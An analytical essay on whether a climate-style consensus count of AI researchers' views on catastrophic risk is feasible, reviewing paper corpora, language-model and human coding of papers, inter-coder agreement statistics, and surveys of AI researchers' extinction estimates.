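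The definition of safety can also affect the result more than the choice of papers does. Silva compared the ten-venue results with a study by Roytburg and Miller, who had filtered conference papers by keyword and then asked a language model to classify them. Of the 1,882 papers they had labelled as safety that Silva could match, only 27.3% met the narrower definition. Silva put 31% in a separate class for reliability and explanation, and another 32.1% in general machine learning. Most of this gap comes from disagreement about whether robustness counts as safety, but some of the papers had only used safety vocabulary in another sense.

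### Safety work at AI companies

Counts of company research have a more basic problem, because they can include only what companies choose to publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and looked for preprints with safety terms in their titles. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. (An earlier version left out some relevant papers because of a bug in their code.) Of these, 31 were on better ways of training AI with human feedback and 19 were on interpretability. Only three studied whether AI systems tend to seek power, and none dealt with controlling systems that developers don't trust.

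Delaney and colleagues did not count the companies' other papers, so their figures can't show what share of company research is about safety. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) classifies 1,178 of the 9,439 generative AI papers in its dataset, or 12.5%, as safety and reliability research. But the dataset combines papers from five AI companies and six American universities, so the percentage doesn't describe company research alone. It is also hard to compare with the conference figures because it includes reliability research and covers only generative AI.

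Even when the total number of published papers is known, unpublished research can distort safety's measured share in either direction. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, had a language model classify 59 outputs from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind by title alone. Safety's share appeared to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Commenters objected that the analysis had missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research, and that companies rarely publish their work on improving their best language models. If a company publishes most of its safety research but withholds most of its capabilities research, safety will make up a larger share of its publications than of its actual research. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies also have reasons to withhold safety research, since it may help competitors or show attackers how to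 get around a defence.

Company papers are still worth coding for their positions on catastrophic risk. But they can't show how a company divides its effort and may not show what its researchers think, because someone has to approve publication.

### The topics closest to catastrophe

Most papers in the conference counts are not specifically about catastrophic risk. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's safety papers. Researchers may work on any of these because they fear a catastrophe, or just because they want a chatbot that works properly.

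Four topics are more closely connected to catastrophic risk. Control research looks for ways to prevent harm from an AI system that may have the wrong goals. Research on scheming and deception studies whether systems mislead people to pursue their own aims. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities such as helping someone build a weapon. Biorisk research deals with biological threats.

| Topic | Silva, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
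|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Biorisk | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **28** | **101** |
| **Share of safety papers** | **1.3%** | **4.3%** |
| **Share of all papers** | **0.04%** | **0.18%** |

The three-conference total is more than three times as high as Silva's, even though Silva's corpus includes those conferences for most of the same years. This is probably partly because Silva left out 2026, which supplied 999 of the 2,328 safety papers. Silva also had separate labels for harm evaluations and audits, which may cover some papers that the other classifier counted as dangerous-capability evaluations. With numbers this small, a few dozen borderline decisions can change the result completely.

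Silva treats the 28 papers as all the safety literature on catastrophic risk, which seems too strict. The same fears often motivate research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, theoretical work on how goal-directed systems behave, monitoring, and experiments with models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. Adding these four topics raises the total to 199 papers (9.1% of safety research) in Silva's corpus and 350 (15%) in the other. Neither total includes red-teaming, although some of it concerns instructions for biological weapons.

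Topic labels are also a poor guide to positions on catastrophic risk, so coders would have to read the papers themselves. A paper on deception might report how often a model lies without mentioning any larger danger, and an interpretability paper might open with a warning about extinction.

These topics are too rare for random sampling to be practical. Lynas and colleagues could learn a lot from 3,000 randomly chosen climate papers because more than a quarter endorsed the view that humans are causing climate change. A random 3,000 from Silva's corpus would contain, on average, about one paper on the four topics closest to catastrophe. Papers on other topics that take a position would add to this, but a study would probably still need to screen the whole corpus. Silva's two-stage method makes that affordable because it cost about 81% less than giving every paper the detailed reading.

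### Attention is not agreement

If a small share of AI papers are about a topic, AI researchers have published little on it relative to their other work, which matters to anyone who thinks the topic is neglected. It doesn't show that they consider the topic unimportant, let alone that they reject the concerns behind it. By ETO's figures, about 90% of AI articles have nothing to do with medicine, but that isn't evidence that the researchers who wrote them doubt AI's medical uses.

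The safety share is a fraction of all papers, while the endorsement rate leaves out papers that are silent on catastrophic risk. A field that devotes 1% of its papers to catastrophic risk could therefore have an endorsement rate anywhere from zero to 100%. Most of the experts in Field's small survey thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet safety made up only about 6% of papers at the leading conferences in 2025. These findings are compatible because people choose research topics according to their skills, their funding and what they can hope to finish, as well as what they think matters.

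The share of safety papers rose more than twentyfold at the three conferences between 2019 and 2026. Greater worry about AI may be part of the reason, but chatbots also gave researchers much more to study. Silva links the growth in red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training to the arrival of these products. Some of this work is also commercially valuable. Delaney and colleagues note that training with human feedback, which began as a safety technique, also made models more helpful to users. A researcher could therefore write several papers in the safety class without having any opinion about catastrophe.

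Disagreement is even harder to find in a safety corpus, because a paper arguing that extinction is a fantasy, or a distraction from present harms, isn't research on making advanced AI safe. Silva's classifier would probably put it under ethics or general machine learning, and ETO would probably exclude it as an argument about policy. If coders read only safety papers, they would find many of the people who accept the risk and few of those who reject it, so they would overestimate the endorsement rate.

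To build a better corpus, researchers could start with every paper from a set of conferences and journals, whatever its topic, and screen for any mention of large-scale harm from AI. They could then search preprints, forum posts and company reports separately, using terms that critics use as well as those that worried researchers use. They should report one endorsement rate for the conference and journal papers and another for the rest, because a forum post doesn't have to pass peer review and one prolific author can write dozens of them.

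## How human and machine coders have classified AI papers

Two studies from 2026 come closest to coding papers for their views on catastrophic risk. In one, a language model recorded whether papers endorsed or contested the risks and remedies they discussed. In the other, three researchers read 81 papers on existential risk from AI. Neither study reported an endorsement rate. A reader could calculate one from the first study, but it would be badly misleading.

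### Contact between safety and ethics

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh looked at how researchers in AI safety and AI ethics deal with each other's work. They collected 1,775 ethics papers, the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 to July 2025. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted to safety alone, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from the output of 35 research organisations and individual researchers. Some of the safety papers are preprints.

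GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, then read the full text of all but 19 papers, which weren't available online. It gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Treating 3 and 4 as high scores produces four groups:

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
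|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. They differ from the silent papers in the climate studies because the scores measure contact between two fields, not whether a paper accepts or rejects a claim. A safety paper that predicts human extinction would be in the disengaged group if it never mentioned AI ethics. An ethics paper that discusses safety research at length would be outside the group even if it took no view on whether AI could be catastrophic.

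Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Some argue that fears of losing control of AI assume it works much better than deployed systems often do. Others argue that attention to future existential threats obscures the harm that present systems have already caused. Including ethics conferences would therefore help a study find papers that reject concerns about catastrophic risk.

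### A climate-style rate from the stances

A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, coded the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. It developed the codebook as it read, adding a code whenever a paper's central content didn't fit an existing one. It then went through all the papers again in a different order, using the complete codebook and revising it where necessary. The final version had 94 codes, each naming a specific risk or remedy, or a connection between them.

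Whenever the model applied a code, it had to quote supporting passages and record the paper's stance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the stances as percentages of 1,254 code applications, which imply these counts:

| Stance | What the paper does | Share | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | Treats the risk as serious, or advocates the remedy | 70.89% | 889 |
| Qualifies | Accepts the risk or remedy only under certain conditions | 26.32% | 330 |
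| Describes | Reports it without taking a position | 1.44% | 18 |
| Contests | Argues that the risk is overstated or misframed, or that the remedy is inadequate or harmful | 1.36% | 17 |

The climate formula leaves out papers without a position, so descriptions drop out. If qualified stances drop out as well, the rate is

889 / (889 + 17) = 98.1%

If they count as uncertain, it is

889 / (889 + 17 + 330) = 71.9%

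The first result is slightly higher than the famous climate figure. The second is 26 percentage points lower, only because the formula handles one category differently. It isn't obvious which is right. Someone who writes that a safeguard works against some attacks and fails against others has a definite opinion, so "uncertain" is a poor description. But the remark is partly a criticism, so dropping it isn't satisfactory either.

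Neither rate measures agreement about catastrophe. The climate study gave each paper one position, but here the average paper contributes between seven and eight stances. A paper that recommends ten remedies has five times the weight of one that recommends two, and the same paper can be counted in both the endorsements and the rejections.

The codes also cover risks and remedies of every kind. Judging by the reported shares, the code for safety tests and benchmarks applies to 88 papers, about five times the number of contested stances the model recorded in total. Endorsing better tests is compatible with any view on extinction. Much of the qualification probably has little to do with catastrophe either, because the theme that papers in both fields most often qualified or contested was the limits of technical safeguards. One paper, for example, notes that methods for reducing toxic language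 can bias a model against marginalised groups.

Only about 55 of the 163 papers touch on the theme closest to catastrophic risk, "Anticipating catastrophe while contesting its framing". The theme includes both papers that warn of a catastrophe and papers that object to how others talk about one, so calculating a rate from this theme alone would still require a fresh reading of the papers.

The small number of contested stances is also suspicious. The model recorded only 17 across all 163 papers, but 32 of the papers are confrontational. At least 15 confrontational papers must therefore have no contested stance recorded, even though the model that sorted the papers classified them as opposing the other field.

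The coding rules suggest two possible explanations. First, the model had to record criticism as either "contests" or "qualifies", so some of the 330 qualified stances may be fairly hostile. If a tenth of them were really rejections, the 98.1% would fall to 94.7%. Second, a paper can oppose one thing by endorsing another. An author who wants governments to focus on biased hiring instead of extinction may be recorded mainly as endorsing the view that biased hiring is a risk. The model also applied a code for the critical examination of AI concepts and narratives to about 26 papers. An author who recommends such scrutiny because they think extinction is hype would presumably be recorded as endorsing the scrutiny.

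The 163 papers were an unusual selection, because each safety or ethics paper had to engage with the other field or combine the concerns of both. That excludes a lot of work by people who worry about catastrophe. One of the two researchers separately used titles and abstracts to label papers by the risks they address, and placed 120 under instrumental goals, which are aims such as gaining power or resources that an AI system might pursue as a means to almost any other end. A paper on this subject was assigned a stance only if it also had enough to do with AI ethics. The collection was not designed to include capabilities papers, because it was meant to represent safety and ethics research.

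### A close reading of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) took almost the opposite approach in *AI going rogue?*. They started with papers about existential risk and read them closely, without a language model. In September 2024 they searched the Web of Science and Scopus, another large database of academic publications, for three groups of terms:

- "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", in combination with "artificial intelligence" or "AI"
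- "AI" or "artificial intelligence" preceded by a word beginning with "uncontroll", such as "uncontrollable"
- "rogue AI" or "rogue artificial intelligence"

(The paper has "and" before the last group, where "or" seems to be meant.)

The search returned 233 results, of which 45 were duplicates. The team checked the titles and any available abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110. They removed another 29 while reading the papers in full, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

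The team included only English-language papers that focused primarily on existential risk, particularly the role of AI, and excluded those that mentioned the risk only briefly. This was reasonable, since they wanted to examine the assumptions behind predictions of disaster and a passing remark reveals few of them. But a climate-style count would need those papers, including any that dismiss extinction in a sentence.

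Readers removed 29 papers, more than a quarter of those that had seemed relevant at first, after reading them in full and finding that they didn't meet the criteria. The readers were judging each paper's subject, which is normally easier to recognise from an abstract than its position.

Bareis and colleagues asked how the papers define AI, how they handle time and probability, and what they say about the social and material conditions AI depends on. They found that many papers treat AI as a competitor to humans, and that a considerable share connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or similar mental states. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common, but hardly any papers discussed chips, investment, infrastructure or politics. The team concluded that the predicted futures are mostly "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have, and that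 policymakers shouldn't give them priority.

The review also describes critical papers as a stark exception in this literature, but it doesn't count them. It uses only "many", "few" or "a small number" for how many papers hold each position, so a reader can't tell whether there are five critical papers or fifteen, or work out an endorsement rate.

A count would have been difficult because the critical papers, as the review describes them, disagree with different things. Thorstad argues that limited resources and the laws of physics will constrain growth in AI, which is an objection to only one route to catastrophe, rapid self-improvement. Hyde's argument is about priorities. It rejects longtermism, an ethical outlook that gives great weight to people in the far future, and holds that it is absurd to think anyone could have obligations to people a million years away. Leggett compares AI that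 escapes human control with a corporate system that already manipulates people for profit, which sounds more like a warning about gradual harm than a denial of danger. Using the codes described earlier, a coder might not record any of the three as explicitly rejecting the possibility statement.

Papers about existential risk vary just as much, so their topic alone doesn't determine how they should be coded. One by Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, which endorses the likelihood statement about as strongly as possible. Another by the same author is about what to do about the possible suffering of AI systems, and may take no position on harm to humans.

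Bareis and colleagues suspect that critics publish outside the two databases. The study's search terms may also have made critics seem rarer than they are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that words for catastrophic risk occurred almost exclusively in the safety papers they studied, so a search for those words would probably miss most papers from the ethics conferences, including some of the confrontational ones.

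Bareis and colleagues are plainly critical of the literature they reviewed. That doesn't disqualify them, and the climate volunteers weren't neutral either. The climate team, however, published totals and disagreement rates. Bareis and colleagues published the list of 81 papers, so others could code them again, but didn't report how often their readers agreed.

### Measuring agreement between coders

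The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of papers that two coders place in the same category. It flatters them when one category is much larger than the others. Suppose two coders each mark 95% of papers as "no position" and the rest as "endorses", entirely at random. They will still agree on about 90% of the papers. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

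Here P<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the rate that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The random coders above would score about 0. These are the main figures for AI papers:

| Study | What the coders judged | Coders | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Engagement, first round | Humans and a model | Not given | 0.48 |
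| | Integration, first round | Humans and a model | Not given | 0.38 |
| | Engagement, after revision | Humans and a model | Not given | 0.68 |
| | Integration, after revision | Humans and a model | Not given | 0.62 |
| Silva | Whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics | Two models | 98% | 0.89 |
| | Whether safety or ethics is central enough | Two models | 85% | 0.46 |
| | Whether the abstract mentions harm to people | Two models | 85% | 0.70 |
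| | Broad topic within safety or ethics | Two models | 85% | 0.83 |
| | Vocabulary used for racial harm | Two models | 96% | 0.46 |

None of these figures is about a paper's position on catastrophic risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh lacked the time and resources to check the stances behind the 98.1% and 71.9% against an independent judgement, so those stances have no agreement figure and the two rates depend entirely on one model's reading. The researchers have published their annotated data, so someone else could do the check.

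### Why the revised kappas are not independent

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested the model's engagement and integration scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. They used the 172 papers that the model had initially placed in the three small groups, plus 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. The first comparison gave a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which are moderate and fair agreement by the usual rules of thumb.

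The two researchers then read the model's explanation wherever the scores differed, and changed their own score if they thought the explanation justified it. The kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62, which count as substantial agreement. The paper calls this independent human verification, but only the first round was independent.

Suppose a person and a model agree on 70 of 100 papers. The person reads the model's reasons for its scores on the other 30 and adopts its score for 15 of them, so they now agree on 85. Agreement would rise by the same amount whether the model's reasons were excellent or wrong but persuasive. Any mistakes they shared on the first 70 papers also remain, because nobody rechecked those scores.

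Agreement between coders before they see each other's work is the best evidence of how clear the categories are, and for these papers it was 0.48 and 0.38. The revised scores may well be better than the originals, because the model had the full text of each paper and could have pointed to a passage that a person had missed. The climate raters also compared their reasons and changed some ratings, which probably improved the result.

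The choice of papers also limits the test. It covered every paper that the model had put in a small group but only 100 of more than 3,300 disengaged papers. It therefore checked thoroughly for papers that the model wrongly included but could easily have missed those it wrongly left out.

### When two models agree

Silva's figures come from a comparison between the main models, from the DeepSeek family, and Gemma 4, a model from a different family. For three of the judgements in the table the two sides agreed 85% of the time, but the kappas are 0.46, 0.70 and 0.83. The difference comes from the amount of agreement that chance would produce. About 77% of the screened papers passed the test of whether safety or ethics was central enough. Two models that usually answer "yes" will often match by accident, and a kappa of 0.46 with 85% agreement implies that chance accounts for roughly 72%:

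(0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

Silva therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which is more stable than kappa when one category dominates, and it is 0.79 for this judgement. The two measures are compatible because the models seldom disagreed overall but were not especially good at identifying the same minority of papers to exclude.

In a study of positions, the papers that reject the risk could be the minority, so the low kappa would be the more worrying number. The last row of the table shows why. Two models judged whether abstracts described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, ethics, both or neither. Both models chose ethics for 230 of the 245 abstracts, agreed on another category for four, and disagreed on 11. They agreed on 96% of abstracts overall, but on only about a quarter of the 15 that at least one model placed outside ethics. Coders who rarely see a rejection could have the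 same trouble, and a high percentage of agreement would hide it.

Agreement between the models also doesn't show that their labels were accurate. One of the study's two authors labelled all 131 cases in which the models disagreed on an important judgement, and sided with the main model in 96 of them, or 73%. In the 30 disagreements about whether to keep a paper at all, the author sided with the second model 18 times. In all 18, the main model had kept a paper that it should have dropped, such as one about bias in the statistical sense. This was partly deliberate, since the instructions told the model to keep doubtful papers for a closer reading. When both models made the same mistake, nobody reviewed it. Only one person did the labelling, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed.

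Excellent agreement between coders doesn't show that their definition is sensible. Silva gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but to far fewer of their safety papers, because the two studies define safety differently. A model can apply either definition consistently without resolving that difference.

### The hardest judgement

The three-conference census might have provided a more direct test. Its researchers wanted to score every safety paper for relevance to existential risk, but left the score out because they found that language models judged this poorly. They noted that even human judgements sometimes contradicted each other. They gave no figures, so this is an informal observation, and clearer instructions or newer models might produce better results.

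Still, it is a discouraging sign for a climate-style count. A coder who can't tell whether a paper bears on existential risk will also struggle to tell whether it implicitly assumes the risk is real. For instance, two coders could reasonably disagree about a paper on detecting deception whose abstract never mentions a disaster. Most of the climate endorsements depended on this kind of inference, and no published agreement figure shows how consistently people or language models would make it for AI papers.

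## Papers that take no position, and what their authors think

The climate formula leaves out every paper that takes no position, which for AI would be nearly all of them. How much this matters depends on why their authors didn't mention catastrophe. They may accept the risk, doubt it, or have had no reason to think about it while writing about something else. Readers can't tell which from the papers alone, but thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys about the risk.

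### How far the silence goes

The best evidence on ordinary machine-learning papers is from before ChatGPT. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and recorded how fully it discussed the possible negative effects of the work. Ninety-eight papers mentioned none, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it. Two annotators read 40% of the papers, and their agreement was substantial.

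An author who mentions no negative effects is very unlikely to have warned of a catastrophe or dismissed the danger, so probably at most two of the 100 papers took a position. The 98% figure may not hold for machine learning today, because the team chose influential papers instead of a random sample and half of the years covered are long past.

The same annotators found that 68% of the papers didn't mention any social need the work might meet. Most authors left out the benefits as well as the harms and wrote about technical problems for technical readers. Still, 32 papers mentioned a social need, while only two mentioned a possible harm.

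Even papers about safety often take no position on catastrophic risk. In Silva's corpus of conference papers, 37% of the 2,182 safety abstracts (about 800) describe no harm to people. An interpretability researcher, for example, may present a new way of looking inside a model without saying what it is for. Other safety abstracts describe harms that are not catastrophic, such as a chatbot's offensive remarks.

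### What authors write when a conference asks about harm

In 2020, NeurIPS required all authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They judged that 185 authors or teams, about 10%, had opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The median statement was 138 words long. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

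Authors could evidently write about harm once asked, but they seem to have written almost nothing about catastrophe. Ashurst and colleagues listed the 30 most frequent words they considered relevant to society. "Privacy" occurs 403 times, "bias" 307 times and "safety" 202 times, and the list contains no word for catastrophe or extinction. This evidence is limited, because "safety" is the last word on the list and "catastrophic" could occur 200 times without appearing there.

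Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) provide a better check in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. They read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted their contents by hand. Efficiency came up in 30% of the statements, bias in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Examples of misuse included fake news and impersonation, and one team noted that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, might have military uses. Nanayakkara and colleagues report no theme of catastrophe or extinction. The least common type of impact they counted appeared in 17 statements, so they might not have created a separate theme for a few passing mentions of catastrophe. If the 300 statements contained no such mentions, the share among all 1,898 would very probably be below 1%, or fewer than 20 papers.

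The instructions help to explain why these papers take no position. Authors had to describe the consequences of their own paper. A slightly faster training method hardly changes the chance of a global disaster, so an author who puts that chance at 30% could honestly leave it out.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and introduced a checklist where authors say whether they discussed negative impacts. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), a paper on using AI to find errors in research, answers in one sentence: "We don't see negative societal impact in this work." The guidelines printed with the question list disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions, privacy and security as examples of harm. Under them, authors doing foundational research are expected to point out a negative application only if there is a direct path to it, so they have little reason to bring up extinction.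 A coder should record the one-sentence answer as "no position", because it is about the impact of one paper and not about whether AI could be harmful.

ICML has more recently required impact statements too. Its template includes a stock sentence for authors who think their work has no consequences that need highlighting. Nobody seems to have published how many ICML authors used it between 2024 and 2026. Such a count would be easy to misread, because authors can copy the sentence without thinking about risk.

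The closest recent count concerns a different requirement, the limitations section that two language processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, make authors include. *What Limits Us?* (2026) found that only 95 of about 16,000 papers from 2022 to 2025 lacked one, and that 50 of those discussed limitations elsewhere. So conferences can get almost everyone to write about a topic. But limitations are the weaknesses of a study, such as a small dataset, and an author can list them without considering effects on society.

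### The documents that do discuss catastrophe

System cards are an important exception to the silence on catastrophic risk. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and the tests the developer ran, published with the model. The leading companies' cards from 2026 discuss catastrophic risk at length, including whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or might escape human control. Companies normally post the cards on their own websites, so conference censuses and journal searches miss them.

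Adding them could change the endorsement rate considerably. Suppose a corpus of 50,000 papers contains 60 that endorse a statement about catastrophic risk and 40 that reject it. The rate is 60%. If researchers then add 50 system cards and code them all as endorsements, it becomes

(60 + 50) / (60 + 50 + 40) = 73%

In this example with invented numbers, a handful of companies could move the result by 13 percentage points with documents that make up 0.1% of the corpus.

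System cards would also be hard to code. A company that tests whether its model could help kill millions of people implicitly endorses the possibility statement, because the test would otherwise be pointless. But concluding that the model is safe to release doesn't commit the company to a position on whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The cards therefore belong with other company reports, outside the main endorsement rate.

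### Three ways to read silence

Cook and colleagues, like Oreskes, thought that many researchers whose climate abstracts stated no position on human-caused warming took it for granted. Critics objected that if silence counts as agreement, a claim must be more settled when fewer abstracts endorse it, and no result could count against the consensus.

That is a good objection when applied to abstracts, and Cook and colleagues could answer it only with the authors' ratings of their own papers.

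It's hard to explain in the same way why AI papers take no position. People who study how to store carbon in soil usually have climate change as a reason, which would disappear if the warming weren't real, but there are good reasons to design a more efficient neural network whether or not AI is dangerous. Climate scientists had also studied the cause of warming for decades before they could treat it as settled. AI researchers never went through a similar stage with catastrophic risk, which technical research agendas had hardly discussed by 2020.

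The subject may also be irrelevant to most papers. The NeurIPS statements support this. Ashurst and colleagues found that the opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers, compared with 2% for applications and 1% for the social aspects of machine learning. The rates for North America, Europe and Asia were all between 9% and 12%, so whether authors wrote about society depended much more on their topic than on where they worked. The organisers had said that very theoretical papers could omit the statement, which must account for some of the difference between topics. The statements cover impacts of every kind, so this is only indirect evidence about catastrophe.

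Finally, authors may be silent because they doubt the risk. Some certainly do doubt it, but authors have little reason to mention extinction in a paper on image recognition, whatever they believe. Worried authors may also have reasons to keep quiet. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may have an incentive to focus on risks that are minor or that don't threaten their own interests or their employer's.

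All three explanations must be true of some authors, and a survey could help show how common each is. If most authors took the risk for granted, nearly everyone should say that it is substantial. If doubt were the main reason for taking no position, most should put the risk close to zero. If the subject were mainly left out because it is irrelevant to their papers, their answers would probably vary a great deal.

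### Asking researchers for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16%. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

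In a separate question, 2,704 respondents estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results, they divided 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having five options probably discourages people from giving a large share to any one. Some respondents may also have thought of disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad.

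AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio describes the method in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was now 10% and the mean was 18%.

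The median doubled in just over a year, but worry probably rose less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their minds. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

The spread of answers is more useful than the average for understanding papers that take no position. AI Impacts used three versions of the question in 2024, which 1,489 people answered in total. 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Nearly half therefore put the risk below 10%. This is not what one would expect if researchers left the risk out of their papers because everybody accepted it, but it is also far from general disbelief.

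### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

The most obvious objection is that nine out of ten people invited to the latest survey didn't reply. If worried researchers are more likely to answer questions about the future of AI, the results will exaggerate how common worry is. AI Impacts wrote in its report on the 2023 survey that it had taken steps to limit bias, and that most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but worried and unworried people within the same group could still have responded at different rates.

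A calculation shows how large the bias would have to be. Suppose people who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer the 2024 survey as everyone else. Their true share would then be

(0.51 / 2) / (0.51 / 2 + 0.49) = 34%

This is well below 51%, but still a third of researchers. The true share could be as low as 5% only if people with this view were about twenty times as likely to answer as everybody else, with around three quarters of them replying compared with 4% of the rest. A difference that large is hard to believe, so the survey is decent evidence that substantial worry is common, even if it can't show that half of researchers share it.

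Another objection is that people who build AI systems have no special ability to predict how those systems will affect civilisation. AI Impacts accepts that even experts' forecasts of this may be inaccurate. This is a serious problem for anybody who wants to know how dangerous AI is, but it matters much less for explaining why papers are silent, since that depends on what authors believe, whether or not they are right.

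The wording of questions also has large effects. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts says the reason for the 56-year gap isn't clear. Since wording can shift a date this much, a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment shouldn't be taken as a precise measure of anyone's beliefs. That figure also covers two outcomes, and a respondent who fears a permanent loss of human power may think extinction unlikely.

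*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* put the same question to 241 language models and reported an overall estimate of 10%. Such a number is easy to get, and its agreement with the 2024 median doesn't confirm it, because the models have learned from texts in which people discuss these risks and sometimes these surveys. Some studies already use language models in place of human respondents, but that would be a poor substitute for asking the researchers whose papers take no position.

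Finally, AI Impacts thinks that the sample under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the six venues. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, describes interviews with twelve current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. But the interviewers, from the non-profit Palisade Research, found people through their own contacts and spoke to a disproportionate number from safety teams, as they acknowledge, so the interviews show that some people at these companies are very worried but can't be used to estimate how many.

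### Asking researchers what worries them most

The organisers of a University College London survey asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and that only 3.4% of them, or about 126, mentioned existential risk. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) also came up more often than existential risk. Karanam gives no response rate.

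The 3.4% depends on how the coders divided the topics. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%. The percentages for all topics add up to about 137%, so some answers must be in more than one category, and the true total is probably a little below 12%. The coders also put a few fears of catastrophe under other headings, such as "environment", where one respondent worried that AI would worsen global warming "to the point society fails".

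Karanam fairly concludes that AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. The subtitle goes further and suggests that they aren't concerned about it. The question can't show that, because respondents had to name what worried them most, and they may have been concerned about extinction too.

Imagine 100 researchers who each think that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and an 80% chance of causing mass unemployment. If they are asked for the probability of extinction, the median answer will be 10%. If they are asked for their greatest worry, all 100 might say unemployment, even though their opinions are the same. But somebody who gives extinction a 1% chance might still name it as their greatest worry, because the loss would be so enormous.

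Asking people about extinction makes them consider something they may never have thought about, and they may pick a round number just to have an answer. Asking an open question avoids this but captures only the first one or two worries that come to mind.

Writing a paper is more like answering an open-ended survey question than a closed one. Nobody asks authors about catastrophe, and they use their limited space for whatever seems most important to the work. In the London survey, about 97% of respondents did not mention existential risk even when asked about their worries, so its absence from a computer vision paper is almost no evidence of the author's opinion.

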